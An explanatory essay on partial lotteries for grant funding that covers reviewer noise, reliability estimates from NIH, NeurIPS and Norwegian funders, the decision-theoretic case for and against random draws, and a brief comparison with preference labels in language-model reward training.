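# Drawing lots among near-tied candidates when evaluators are noisy

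## What is a partial lottery, and which problem is it meant to solve?

In a partial lottery, evaluators first sort the candidates, and a random draw then fills some of the remaining places. Its main users so far are research funders. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2024), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, describe it as an addition to peer review for use when reviewers can no longer tell the applications apart.

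A panel might have money for 30 of 100 grant proposals. Three reviewers score each proposal from 1 to 6, in hundredths of a point, and the panel ranks the proposals by their average scores. The proposal in 25th place has 4.4 and the one in 40th place has 4.1. The funding line, the point in the ranking where the money runs out, falls between 30th and 31st place. The proposals on either side of it are perhaps two hundredths of a point apart, but only the higher-ranked one gets a grant.

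### Scores, noise and near ties

Whether two hundredths of a point mean anything depends on how scores come about. The simplest model has three parts:

score = true quality + evaluator's leniency + error

Leniency is an evaluator's habit of scoring everyone higher than colleagues do, for example by half a point. Error is anything else specific to that one reading, such as a misunderstood method or the reviewer's tiredness. Together they make up the noise, the part of a score that would change if another equally competent evaluator, or the same one on another day, gave it. Two candidates are in a near tie when the difference between their scores is small compared with the noise. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) explains that the Swiss National Science Foundation uses a model of this kind, in which each proposal has a hidden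 true quality and the scores scatter around it in ways that depend on the reviewer.

Some invented numbers show how the model behaves. Suppose leniency and error each have a standard deviation of half a point, and every proposal has its own three reviewers. The difference between two proposals' averages then has a standard deviation of about 0.58 from noise alone. If the proposal in 25th place really is 0.3 points better than the one in 40th, a fresh set of reviewers would still put them in the wrong order about 30% of the time. For places 30 and 31, with a true gap of 0.02, the figure is 49%. A proposal of true quality 5.4 would practically never fall behind one of 3.0. So the same panel can be reliable about the ends of its ranking and close to useless about the middle. (The calculation probably flatters the panel, since it takes the observed gaps at face value. Part of what spreads the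 scores out is noise, and the true gaps will tend to be smaller.)

The panel can lower the error rate for places 25 and 40 from 30% to 23% by having the same three reviewers read all 100 proposals, because each reviewer's leniency then affects every candidate equally. Goldberg and colleagues make the same point about reviewers who interpret the scale differently. Alternatively, using twelve reviewers per proposal instead of three would halve the noise and bring the rate down to about 15%, but require four times as much reading. Places 30 and 31 would still be ranked in the wrong order 47% of the time.

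Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, use a more careful version of the model for their computer simulations. They doubt that a proposal has one objective quality, so they replace it with a "reference evaluation", the verdict this particular panel would reach with unlimited knowledge, time and resources. They also add a bias term, which multiplies an attribute that ought not to matter, such as the applicant's gender, by how strongly it sways the panel. Bias needs its own term because, unlike noise, it does not average out over more reviewers. If all reviewers favour famous universities, a second panel will favour them too.

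Their model also allows for coarse grades. If the three reviewers in the example had been limited to whole points from 1 to 6, only 16 averages would have been possible, so some of the 100 proposals would have tied exactly.

A tight budget makes this worse. The US National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of biomedical research, once set its funding cutoff beyond the top 50% of applications. By 2016 the cutoff was around the top 10% at some of its institutes, according to Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*. They argue that an applicant can survive a disagreement among reviewers when the cutoff is generous, but that a single negative assessment is often enough to get a proposal rejected when it is strict. They also cite a National Science Foundation report in which reviewers rated 68% of applications as meritorious, but only a third of those were funded.

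### Three forms of partial lottery

Feliciani and colleagues sort the lotteries that funders actually run by how much they leave to the draw.

In a tie-break lottery, the panel ranks all candidates as usual and draws lots only among those tied at the funding line. An ordinary panel would normally settle such ties by discussing them again. The draw affects few applicants. In *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*, a study at the Swiss National Science Foundation, panels resorted to random selection for 8 of 134 applications. A strict tie-break would do little to help the panel in the example, because 4.28 and 4.26 are not tied. The Swiss foundation's statistical method avoids this problem by treating as tied all proposals whose quality interval (the range in which their true quality plausibly lies) includes the funding line.

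A lottery with a bypass has a pool whether or not any proposals are tied. The panel funds the outstanding proposals directly, rejects the weak ones, and enters the remaining good ones in the draw. In *The Luck of the Draw*, Lewis-Wilson, Towers and Wykeham (2023) report that the British charity Wellcome had a committee sort applications into Gold, Silver and Bronze, gave Gold priority for funding, and used a short computer script to choose at random among Silver. The bypass protects excellent proposals from bad luck, and the pool gives a chance to risky ones that some reviewers dislike. The share of grants awarded by lot varies widely. A funder might award 10% or 90% of its grants this way, and either scheme would have the same label.

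In a draw among all fundable proposals, the panel decides only which proposals are good enough to enter. Even the one the reviewers liked best must go through the draw, with the same chance as the others.

The rules give these selection probabilities (a candidate's chance of being chosen, given the scores and the rule) for the panel with 30 grants. The tie-break row assumes that places 28 to 33 are exactly tied. The bypass row assumes that the panel funds the top 24 outright and puts places 25 to 40 into the pool. The fundable row assumes that the panel finds 60 proposals good enough to fund.

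| Rule | 1st place | 30th place | 40th place | 90th place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ranking | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tie-break at the line | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Lottery with a bypass | 100% | 38% | 38% | 0% |
| Draw among all fundable | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Draw among all applicants | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Only the bypass row matches the diagnosis above, that the panel can trust its judgement at the top and bottom but not in between. The draw among all fundable proposals discards whatever the reviewers know about the difference between 1st place and 60th, so justifying it requires either a stronger claim about how little they know or a reason for drawing lots other than noise.

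Sources sometimes disagree about which form of lottery a funder uses. Feliciani and colleagues list Germany's Volkswagen Foundation under the bypass form, and *To fund or not to fund?* describes a jury there that first picks its favourites and leaves the other good proposals to the lottery. But Goldberg and colleagues count the same foundation among those that draw uniformly from all proposals above a threshold. The rules of a particular call are a safer guide than the funder's name.

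### Why nobody draws from all applicants

The last row of the table is a full lottery. Daniel Greenberg, an American science journalist, proposed one in 1998. He observed that reviewers rate most applicants as meritorious, and argued that a funder might as well distribute its money at random among the qualified and save the cost of the panels. Feliciani and colleagues know of no funder that has done so.

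The likely reason is that a full lottery discards the part of peer review that works. Fang and Casadevall sharply criticize reviewers' ability to rank good proposals, but still hold that experts can generally weed out infeasible and badly conceived ones. If 40 of the 100 proposals in the example are not worth funding, a draw among all 100 would on average give those 40 proposals 12 of the 30 grants. Applicants would also have little reason to write a good proposal and some reason to submit several bad ones. Legitimacy may be another reason. A review of funding models, *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, considers lotteries reasonable only after an evaluation, and takes seriously the worry that a smaller role for peer review would reduce public trust in funders.

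Two recent schemes look like exceptions because they hold the draw before reviewing proposals. In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) studied a German programme for innovative university teaching. In its 2024 round, applicants submitted expressions of interest of at most 1,500 characters. The foundation checked these for formal eligibility and drew 500 of the 5,792 that passed. Only those 500 could submit a full proposal; 461 did, and after peer review the foundation funded 152. Denmark's Villum Foundation did much the same with research ideas in the natural and technical sciences. According to its call page, *Villum Experiment 2025*, it received 1,207 expressions of interest and gave out 350 tickets to submit a proposal, and a panel then reviewed the proposals without knowing the applicants' names.

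Both schemes are full lotteries for the right to apply, because the draw includes people whose ideas no reviewer has judged, but nobody receives a grant without passing peer review. Lottery-first schemes also address a different problem. Villum Foundation wanted fewer applications, because low success rates waste researchers' time and overloaded panels choose badly. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* (2026), a guide from a coalition for reforming research assessment, likewise says that such "pre-lotteries" mainly reduce applicants' workload. They do nothing about near ties, since the German reviewers still had 461 proposals to judge and a funding line around the 152nd.

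### Where the idea came from

Most later writers cite the "modified lottery" of the microbiologists Fang and Casadevall, who sketched it in a newspaper article in 2014 and set it out in full in 2016 as a reform of the National Institutes of Health. Reviewers first decide which applications are meritorious, and a computer then assigns those random priorities and funds them in that order until the money is gone. The pool should be two or three times as large as the budget allows. If there is money for 10% of applications, the pool would hold the top 20 to 30%, and each would have a chance between a third and a half. Applications that lose the draw go into the next one four months later without being rewritten, and no researcher may enter more than one application per draw. This is a draw among all fundable proposals, in the terms used above. Fang and Casadevall defend it by arguing that the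 existing system is "already in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random", an empirical claim that can be disputed.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand was already using a lottery for its Explorer Grants when the essay appeared, and Fang and Casadevall mention the scheme. Goldberg and colleagues date its start to 2013. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) calls the council the first major government funder to do this. As of August 2016, Barnett could find no other agency "bold enough" to follow (*Funding by Lottery*, 2016).

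### The same problem in the training of language models

Outside grant funding, evaluators also face near-equal candidates when they judge the output of language models, which are programs that generate text. Such judgements are one common way to improve a model. The developer has the model produce two answers to the same prompt, such as a medical question, and asks a rater, who may be a person or another AI system, which is better. The two answers and the rater's choice, called the label, form a preference pair. Developers collect many of these pairs because most people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score either one out of ten.

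Raters cannot read everything that a model will write in training, so the developer uses the pairs to build a reward model that stands in for them. The reward model is usually a language model altered to return a number for each output instead of more text. Training adjusts it until the outputs that raters preferred tend to get higher numbers. The language model then generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the pairs directly.

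To get from "A beat B" to a number for each, the developer needs an assumption about how scores and choices hang together. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two outputs. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 0.2 gives 55%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to every output's score would not change it. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' labels most probable.

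This closely resembles the model of grant scores. One rater judges both outputs, so the rater's leniency cancels out, as it does when the same reviewers read every proposal. The verdict then depends on the difference in quality plus error, and the Bradley–Terry curve describes how often error reverses the verdict. Two outputs are nearly tied when this happens close to 50% of the time.

A grant panel that recognises a near tie can stop and draw lots, but a rater who has to choose between two equally good answers will pick one more or less at random. Unless the form has an option for "about the same", that choice enters the training data in the same format as a choice between a good answer and a dangerous one.

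## How well do evaluators tell close candidates apart?

The panel in the example above would put the proposals in 25th and 40th place in the wrong order 30% of the time. The same calculation works for any two candidates. Suppose they truly differ by d, each has m reviewers of its own, and a single reviewer's score scatters around the true quality with a standard deviation of s, which covers leniency and error together. Averaging m scores divides the noise variance by m, and subtracting one average from the other adds the two variances up. The gap between the averages therefore scatters around d with a standard deviation of s·√(2/m), and the better candidate comes out ahead with probability

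P(correct order) = Φ(d·√(m/2) / s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If d = 0.2 and s = 1, with three reviewers per candidate, the expression in the brackets is 0.245. The panel then gets the order right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For the panel to be right 95% of the time, the expression has to reach 1.645, which takes about 136 reviewers per candidate. Halving the gap would quadruple that number.

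| True gap d (with s = 1) | 1 reviewer each | 3 reviewers each | 10 reviewers each | Reviewers each for 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 56% | 60% | 67% | 136 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 73% | 87% | 22 |
| 1 | 76% | 89% | 99% | 6 |
| 2 | 92% | 99% | over 99% | 2 |

The value s = 1 is close to an estimate from real reviews. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, fitted the model of quality, leniency and error to about 6,000 review scores from the 2014 round of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They defined quality as the part of a score that all reviewers of a paper share, and estimated a variance of 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for error. One reviewer's error was therefore about as large as the spread of quality across submissions. A gap of 0.2 times that spread is about seven places in a field of 100, near a funding line at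 30th place.

No funder can hire 136 reviewers per proposal. In 2008 an advisory group recommended that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) use "optimally 4 or more". *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, a statistical response, objected that this did not specify a number, even though the precision of the scores depends on it. With s = 1, four reviewers would order our two candidates correctly 61% of the time.

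### Reliability

Nobody can observe true quality, so studies cannot measure d directly. They can measure how far reviewers of the same candidate agree. The usual statistic is reliability, or the intraclass correlation: the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between candidates. If q is the standard deviation of true quality in the pool, then

reliability of one reviewer's score = q² / (q² + s²)

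reliability of an average of m scores = q² / (q² + s²/m)

The reliability of a single reviewer's score is also the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same candidates. When q = s = 1, it is 0.5, and the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.75.

Researchers commonly call a reliability of 0.75 "good", but a panel with that reliability correctly orders two candidates 0.2 standard deviations apart only 60% of the time. Reliability describes the whole pool, where two candidates picked at random differ by more than one standard deviation on average. A panel can therefore have high reliability and still do little better than chance at ordering candidates who are close together.

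A single grant reviewer's score has low reliability, though averaging several scores raises it. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) analysed 2,076 NIH applications and 72 from a biomedical programme reviewed through the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Both sets ranged from the best applications to the worst. One reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34 at NIH and 0.37 at the institute, and the average of three reviewers' scores reached 0.61 and 0.64. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) started from 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review. The researchers calculate that the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, but the funders had between three and five on average.

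A reliability of 0.34 means that the standard deviation of reviewer error (s) is about 1.4 times the standard deviation of true quality among candidates (q). If three such reviewers scored each candidate, they would correctly order two candidates whose true quality differs by 0.2q 57% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 263 reviewers per candidate.

Funders would probably reduce s only slightly by having the same people read every application. This looked worthwhile for the invented panel because the example assumed that leniency matters as much as error. In the NeurIPS data, leniency was only about a sixth of the noise variance. Hesselberg and colleagues found that removing every reviewer's habitual harshness or generosity would cut disagreement by roughly 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications. Reviewers chosen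 for their subject expertise disagreed about 15% more than predicted for other reviewers, possibly because experts see more to argue about, or because funders send them the most complex applications.

### When two panels judge the same candidates

Panels discuss proposals as well as averaging their scores, and discussion might correct individual readers' mistakes. Giving several panels the same proposals would test whether it does.

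*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, all of which NIH had funded, some only after revision. The 83 individual ratings had an estimated reliability of zero, with a 95% confidence interval up to 0.14. Pier and colleagues concluded that a review's outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), a report from their university, quotes one explanation, that reviewers were consistent with themselves but differed in how they converted the weaknesses they saw into scores. However, each reviewer gave only about two ratings, so the study could hardly separate lasting leniency from one-off error.

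*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports how discussion affected agreement in the same project. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Before the meetings, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, because different panels had converged on different verdicts. A funder normally runs one panel per call, so it sees the agreement within that panel but not the disagreement between panels.

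Cortes and Lawrence, who organised NeurIPS in 2014, sent a random tenth of that year's submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with 22 in common, so rerunning the review would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of them. Committees accepting papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, compared with 77% under random choice.

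Ordinary reviewer noise is enough to explain these numbers, without assuming that the committees were careless. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.586. If scores follow a bell curve and each committee accepts the top 22.7%, that correlation implies that the committees would disagree about 22% of all papers and that each would reject 49% of the papers the other accepted. Both figures are very close to the actual results.

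Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective. They used the area chairs' notes on which decisions could move up or down, and the categories for talks and highlighted papers.

| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | Improvement over random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
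| Talks and highlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All accepted except those marked as movable down | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| All accepted | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| All accepted plus rejections marked as movable up | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

The committees did little better than chance at agreeing on the very top papers. One selected 29 papers for talks and highlights and the other selected 25, with three in common. This may be partly because these choices also depend on breadth of interest, which is more a matter of taste than quality is. But agreement also weakened in the 16% row, where breadth of interest plays no special role.

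Not every split decision was a near tie. In 24 cases, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts. The organisers also showed both sets of reviews to the chairs responsible for papers on which the committees had disagreed. The chairs called the paper borderline, with no real disagreement, in 48% of their answers, stood by their own committee in 45%, and sided with the other one in 7%. Sometimes one committee had found a faulty proof or close earlier work that the other had missed, and more careful reading can fix that kind of error. But hasty reading cannot explain all the disagreement. In a parallel survey, co-authors ranking their own joint papers disagreed about the order roughly a third of the time, and they presumably knew the papers well.

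A less secure estimate is available for ICLR, another machine learning conference. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, used the public scores of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025 to simulate pairs of committees. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years. These estimates are probably a little low, because when Huang tested the method on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it gave 21.9%, while the real committees had disagreed on 26.6%.

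A small comparison at the Volkswagen Foundation found a similar pattern in grants. Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues (2025), in *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?*, compared a conventional panel with distributed peer review, in which the applicants in a call score one another's proposals. The applicants chose 10 proposals and the panel 11, with only three in common. But the panel had shortlisted nine of the applicants' ten and discussed eight of them. Both groups weighted the criteria similarly and valued originality most. They largely agreed on which proposals were promising but disagreed on which should win. Some of the disagreement may come from the procedures, which differed as well as the people, and the overlap is a rough figure because each group chose only about ten winners.

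All of this evidence concerns agreement, and evaluators can agree without being accurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that judged papers by their number of references would agree and still choose badly. Finding out whether high scores predict later success requires different evidence.

### The objection from restricted range

Pier's reliability of zero comes from 25 applications in roughly the top 18% of the field. Erosheva and colleagues therefore object to treating it as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary, as other writers have done. Reliability compares the spread of quality, q, with the noise, s. Removing the weaker proposals reduces q but not s, so reliability falls even if the reviewers are just as accurate. This effect, called range restriction, also appears at the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders. Its reviewers disagreed least in absolute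 terms, but its scores were the most tightly bunched and its reliability was the lowest, at 0.18.

Erosheva and colleagues ranked the applications in their two complete data sets by average score, discarded the weakest and recalculated reliability. Three-person averages had a reliability above 0.6 across the full range, but the estimate was zero once fewer than about 70% of applications remained. Among the weakest applications, the estimate fell to zero only within the bottom 40 to 45%. Reviewers apparently distinguish bad from very bad better than good from excellent. However, with only two or three reviewers per proposal, the standard methods can produce an estimate of exactly zero even when the true reliability is positive.

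However, the demonstration exaggerates the drop in reliability because it uses the same scores to select proposals and to measure reliability. Removing proposals with poor average scores narrows the differences between averages but doesn't change how much reviewers disagree about each remaining proposal. In the normal model with NIH's single-reviewer reliability of 0.34, keeping the top 70% of proposals lowers reliability to about 0.08 if one reuses the same scores, but only to about 0.26 if new reviewers score the remaining proposals.

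Pier's team did use new reviewers. For the top 18%, the same model gives a reliability of about 0.10 if NIH picked its winners by true quality, and about 0.21 if it picked them by the average of three noisy scores. The real process may lie between the two. The confidence interval in Pier's study, 0 to 0.14, includes only the lower figure. Range restriction therefore explains a good part of the zero estimate, and perhaps all of it, but the reviewers may also have been somewhat noisier than usual.

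A similar problem affects the agreement rates in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81 to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35% of the best. On a scale where 1 is best, scores from 1.0 to 1.9 counted as fundable and scores from 2.0 to 5.0 as unfundable, so two reviewers could differ by two points about a weak application and still count as agreeing. Measured in points, they disagreed more about the weak applications than about the strong ones.

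The objection defeats the broad version of the argument for lotteries. Three reviewers as reliable as those measured at NIH would rank a proposal above another that was two standard deviations worse about 96% of the time. So Fang and Casadevall's claim that funding is already a lottery in all but name cannot be right about the whole pool.

It weakens the narrow version much less. A funder with money for a tenth of its applicants eventually has to choose among strong proposals, however well its reviewers can rank the others. Low reliability in that group correctly reflects that the remaining differences are small compared with the noise. The probability of ranking two particular candidates correctly depends on d, m and s, and removing weak proposals from the pool changes none of these. If two strong candidates are 0.2 apart, the chance of ranking them correctly is 57% both before and after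 the restriction.

Erosheva and colleagues also reply that the reviewers in these data had to place each proposal on a scale from excellent to hopeless. Reviewers might do better if a funder gave them only the strong proposals and asked for direct comparisons, or brought in separate reviewers for the last stage. That would mean a smaller s. The existing scores can't rule this out, and testing it would take an experiment. The gain would have to be large, since ordering candidates 0.2 apart correctly 80% of the time with three reviewers each would require s to fall from 1.4 to about 0.3.

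### Score compression and AI-written proposals

The range of scores in a pool can also narrow without anyone removing the weak proposals. Evaluators for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships score proposals out of 100, with a quality threshold of 70%. About 20% of proposals fell below it in previous years, but only about 5% did in the latest evaluations, according to *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* (Bulla and Mikula, 2026). Bulla and Mikula link the change to researchers' use of language models, which they argue has separated a proposal's form from its scientific substance.

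Language models could plausibly cause the compression, because they can repair muddled writing and missing sections, faults that help reviewers recognise a weak proposal. If those faults disappear and reviewers' noise stays the same, more candidates end up nearly tied. But Bulla and Mikula claim only that the compression "coincides with" the adoption of language models, and it also coincides with other changes.

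The timing does not fit well with a simple version of their account. Munger's *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* describes their series as very steady from 2018 to 2024, with a jump in 2025. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so applicants had access to it for at least two rounds in which the scores barely moved. If they had adopted it gradually, scores should have risen gradually. The models could have only recently become good enough to affect scores, but some other change in 2025 would explain the jump equally well.

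*“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded* (Science|Business) reports about 17,000 applicants, up from 10,360 in 2024. Strong newcomers could explain only part of the drop in the share of proposals below the threshold. If 20% of the 2024 proposals fell below it, that was about 2,070 proposals, and adding 6,640 flawless ones would have lowered the share only to 12%. At 5%, only 850 of the 17,000 fell below the threshold, so the sort of proposal that used to fail must have become rarer or reviewers must have begun to pass it.

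The figures cannot separate those two possibilities. Reviewers may have become more generous, or may have started using language models themselves. The scoring procedure can also change. *Comparison of Evaluations of Grant Proposals With and Without Numerical Scoring*, by Buljan, Pina and colleagues, studied a sister programme in which individual experts stopped giving numerical scores in 2020 and wrote comments instead. High scores in these programmes also predate language models. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research*, published in 2015, found generally high scores and high agreement between raters.

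Circumstantial evidence suggests that AI contributed to the jump in fellowship scores. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports a Research on Research Institute analysis of 12 funders, in which applications rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. In the magazine's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, the institute's director, James Wilsdon, lists "quality compression" among the problems that AI agents now create for funders. AI-assisted writing is probably the most likely single cause of the jump, but this is a guess. A funder could test it by having today's reviewers score a mixture of 2023 and 2025 proposals without knowing the year. If the 2025 proposals still scored higher, that would mean the proposals had changed rather than the reviewers, and the funder could then compare applicants who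 used AI with those who did not.

Whatever its cause, a shortage of failing proposals does not show that the choice of winners has become a lottery. The 5% figure describes the bottom of the scale, and the fellowships go to those at the top. If reviewers gave every proposal ten extra points, the bottom of the scale would empty but the ranking would not change. Testing whether the ranking is still reliable would require two panels to score the same fellowship proposals, as at NeurIPS. The increase in applications is a more direct reason to expect unreliable selection. It cut the success rate from 16.4% to 9.6%, so some proposals scoring 97 out of 100 went unfunded, and at NeurIPS the committees' advantage over chance shrank as selection became stricter.

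## Does noise by itself justify drawing lots?

Noise by itself does not justify drawing lots. The most common argument for a lottery is that reviewers cannot distinguish between proposals near the funding line, and the evidence from NIH and NeurIPS supports this premise. But a funder that cannot tell two proposals apart loses nothing by drawing lots, funding the one with the slightly higher score, or funding the one that arrived first. A draw is justified only if it has some advantage over these alternatives.

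### A funder that trusts its probabilities

If a funder has a full probability model of how true quality varies across proposals and how scores scatter around it, some non-random rule will do at least as well in expected quality as the best lottery. Goldberg and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 2.1.

Suppose a funder has reviewers' scores for 100 proposals and must pick 30. There are finitely many possible sets of 30, and each has an expected value under the model given the scores, so at least one set has the highest. A lottery picks each set with some probability, so its expected value is a weighted average of the sets' expected values and cannot exceed the highest. This is true whatever scores the reviewers give, so a funder that always picks a set with the highest expected value does at least as well overall as one that uses a lottery.

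This argument doesn't depend on the reviewers being good. If their scores were pure noise, every set of proposals would have the same expected value, and a lottery would do no better on average than choosing alphabetically. The top-scored proposal of 100 is often not the best one, but if the reviews are equally reliable and their errors are bell-shaped, no other proposal is more likely to be the best.

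The proposition also covers any goal that depends only on the ranking and the proposals' true qualities, such as finding breakthroughs. A draw is no better than a fixed choice at finding unpredictable breakthroughs, and a funder with some clue about where they might occur should use it. The unpredictability of breakthroughs is therefore not a reason to gamble, although some supporters of lotteries argue that it is.

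Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026), in *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, found this result in real data, although they favour lotteries. They scored about 4,400 researchers on publications and citations over five years, then searched for the funding rule that would have given the most money to those who did best in the next five. One setting controlled how much the rule explored instead of backing the highest scorers. The search set it to zero, even in the version that selected researchers by lot, which ended up funding only five people. They conclude that a funder has to add exploration as a separate goal, because maximising expected impact will not produce it.

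The concentration is extreme partly because they assume that money does as much good for a researcher who already has plenty as for one who has none. With diminishing returns, the best rule would spread the money more widely, but it could do that with fixed shares, so diminishing returns are not a reason to draw lots either.

### What a draw costs

Near the funding line, the loss from drawing lots is very small. In the earlier example with q = s = 1 and three reviewers per proposal, average scores had a reliability of 0.75. On average, that fraction of an observed gap reflects a real difference:

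expected gap in quality = 0.75 × observed gap

If one proposal scores 0.2 higher than another, it is on average 0.15 standard deviations better in quality, and it is the better proposal in about 58% of such cases. A coin toss picks the lower-scored proposal half the time, so it lowers expected quality by 0.075 standard deviations compared with choosing the higher-scored one. At an exact tie, the toss makes no difference to expected quality.

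Noisier reviewers reduce the loss from drawing lots but never turn it into a gain. The loss would be about 0.06 at a reliability of 0.61, the figure for three NIH reviewers, and zero at a reliability of zero.

Under the same assumptions, a full lottery would lower the winners' average true quality. For the panel with 100 proposals and 30 grants, that average, in standard deviations above the average applicant, would be roughly as follows.

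| Rule | Average quality of the winners |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary ranking | 1.00 |
| Top 24 funded, 6 grants drawn among places 25 to 40 | 0.98 |
| Draw among the top 60 | 0.56 |
| Draw among all 100 | 0 |

A panel that made no mistakes would reach 1.16. The narrow lottery in the second row lowers the result by about 0.02, while dropping one of the three reviewers would lower it by about 0.06. So even a modest benefit in fairness, cost or incentives could justify the narrow lottery. A draw among all 60 fundable proposals loses over two-fifths of what the panel's ranking achieves, and would need a much stronger justification.

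Some designers of lotteries now accept that drawing lots loses some utility. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) measure this loss, which they call "regret", relative to simply choosing the top-scored candidates. They look for lotteries that keep regret small while ensuring that a change in one review shifts candidates' chances only slightly. These lotteries give the funder a more stable selection process, but not better winners.

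### A funder that trusts no model

Proposition 2.1 assumes that the funder can attach probabilities to everything. Goldberg and colleagues doubt that real funders can. They argue that statistical models of reviewer error have performed poorly in practice, and that funders have no record of true quality to check a model against. Review scales are arbitrary, so a proposal scoring 5 may not be worth exactly one point more than a proposal scoring 4. It is also hard to predict whether research will eventually succeed. Economists call this situation, where the decision-maker knows what could happen but not how likely it is, Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

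A funder in this position might still be able to give each proposal a quality interval. If one proposal's interval lies entirely above another's, the first is better. If the intervals overlap, either could be better, and the funder makes no claim about which is more likely. It then judges a selection rule by how many of the best proposals the rule would be expected to pick if the true ranking were the least favorable one the intervals allow.

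Suppose ten candidates' intervals all overlap, so that any ordering of the ten is possible, and the funder can choose three. If the funder makes a fixed choice, it can't guarantee including any of the true top three, because all of them could be among the seven it left out. In a uniform draw, every candidate has a 30% chance of being chosen, so the expected number of the top three chosen is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, whichever three they are.

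No rule can guarantee choosing more than 0.9 of the three best candidates on average. The ten selection probabilities have to add up to 3, so the three lowest add up to at most 0.9, and in the worst case those three belong to the best candidates. Goldberg and colleagues describe this as a game in which the funder commits to its probabilities and an opponent then picks the true ranking. If the funder's choice is fixed, the opponent can rank the chosen candidates last. Goldberg and colleagues' MERIT algorithm extends the idea to intervals that overlap only partly.

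### Is the worst case the right standard?

The guarantee of 0.9 is an average over all possible draws. Any one draw still has a 29% chance of missing all three of the best candidates. Once the funder has drawn the three names, the choice is fixed and the worst case is zero again. The argument therefore applies only to a funder that evaluates its procedure before the draw. Decision theorists disagree about whether randomising at that stage helps someone who faces unknown probabilities. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) presents a model in which it brings no benefit, because mixing the options can change how the decision-maker finds it best to perceive the uncertainty.

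The result also depends on counting top candidates instead of adding up quality. Suppose the funder knows only that each of the ten candidates has a true quality between 4.1 and 4.4. If it wants to guarantee as much total quality as possible, a draw has no advantage, because all three winners could be worth 4.1 with a draw or a fixed choice. The draw helps only if the funder compares its winners with the best three it could have had. A fixed choice can then fall short by 0.3 per grant, and a uniform draw by at most 0.21 in expectation. This comparison is reasonable for a funder that expects criticism for missed opportunities. But in a near tie, a missed opportunity is by definition small, and counting top candidates gives no credit for funding the fourth-best, even if it is a hundredth of a point behind the third.

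A more basic problem is that the worst case ignores any information in the scores about the order of proposals whose intervals overlap. Complete ignorance is a strong assumption after three experts have read every proposal. A funder could instead give a range for the chance that the higher-scored of two proposals is better. If the range is 52% to 65%, funding the higher-scored one guarantees at least a 52% chance of being right, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the range is 45% to 65%, the guarantee falls to 45%, which is worse than the coin toss.

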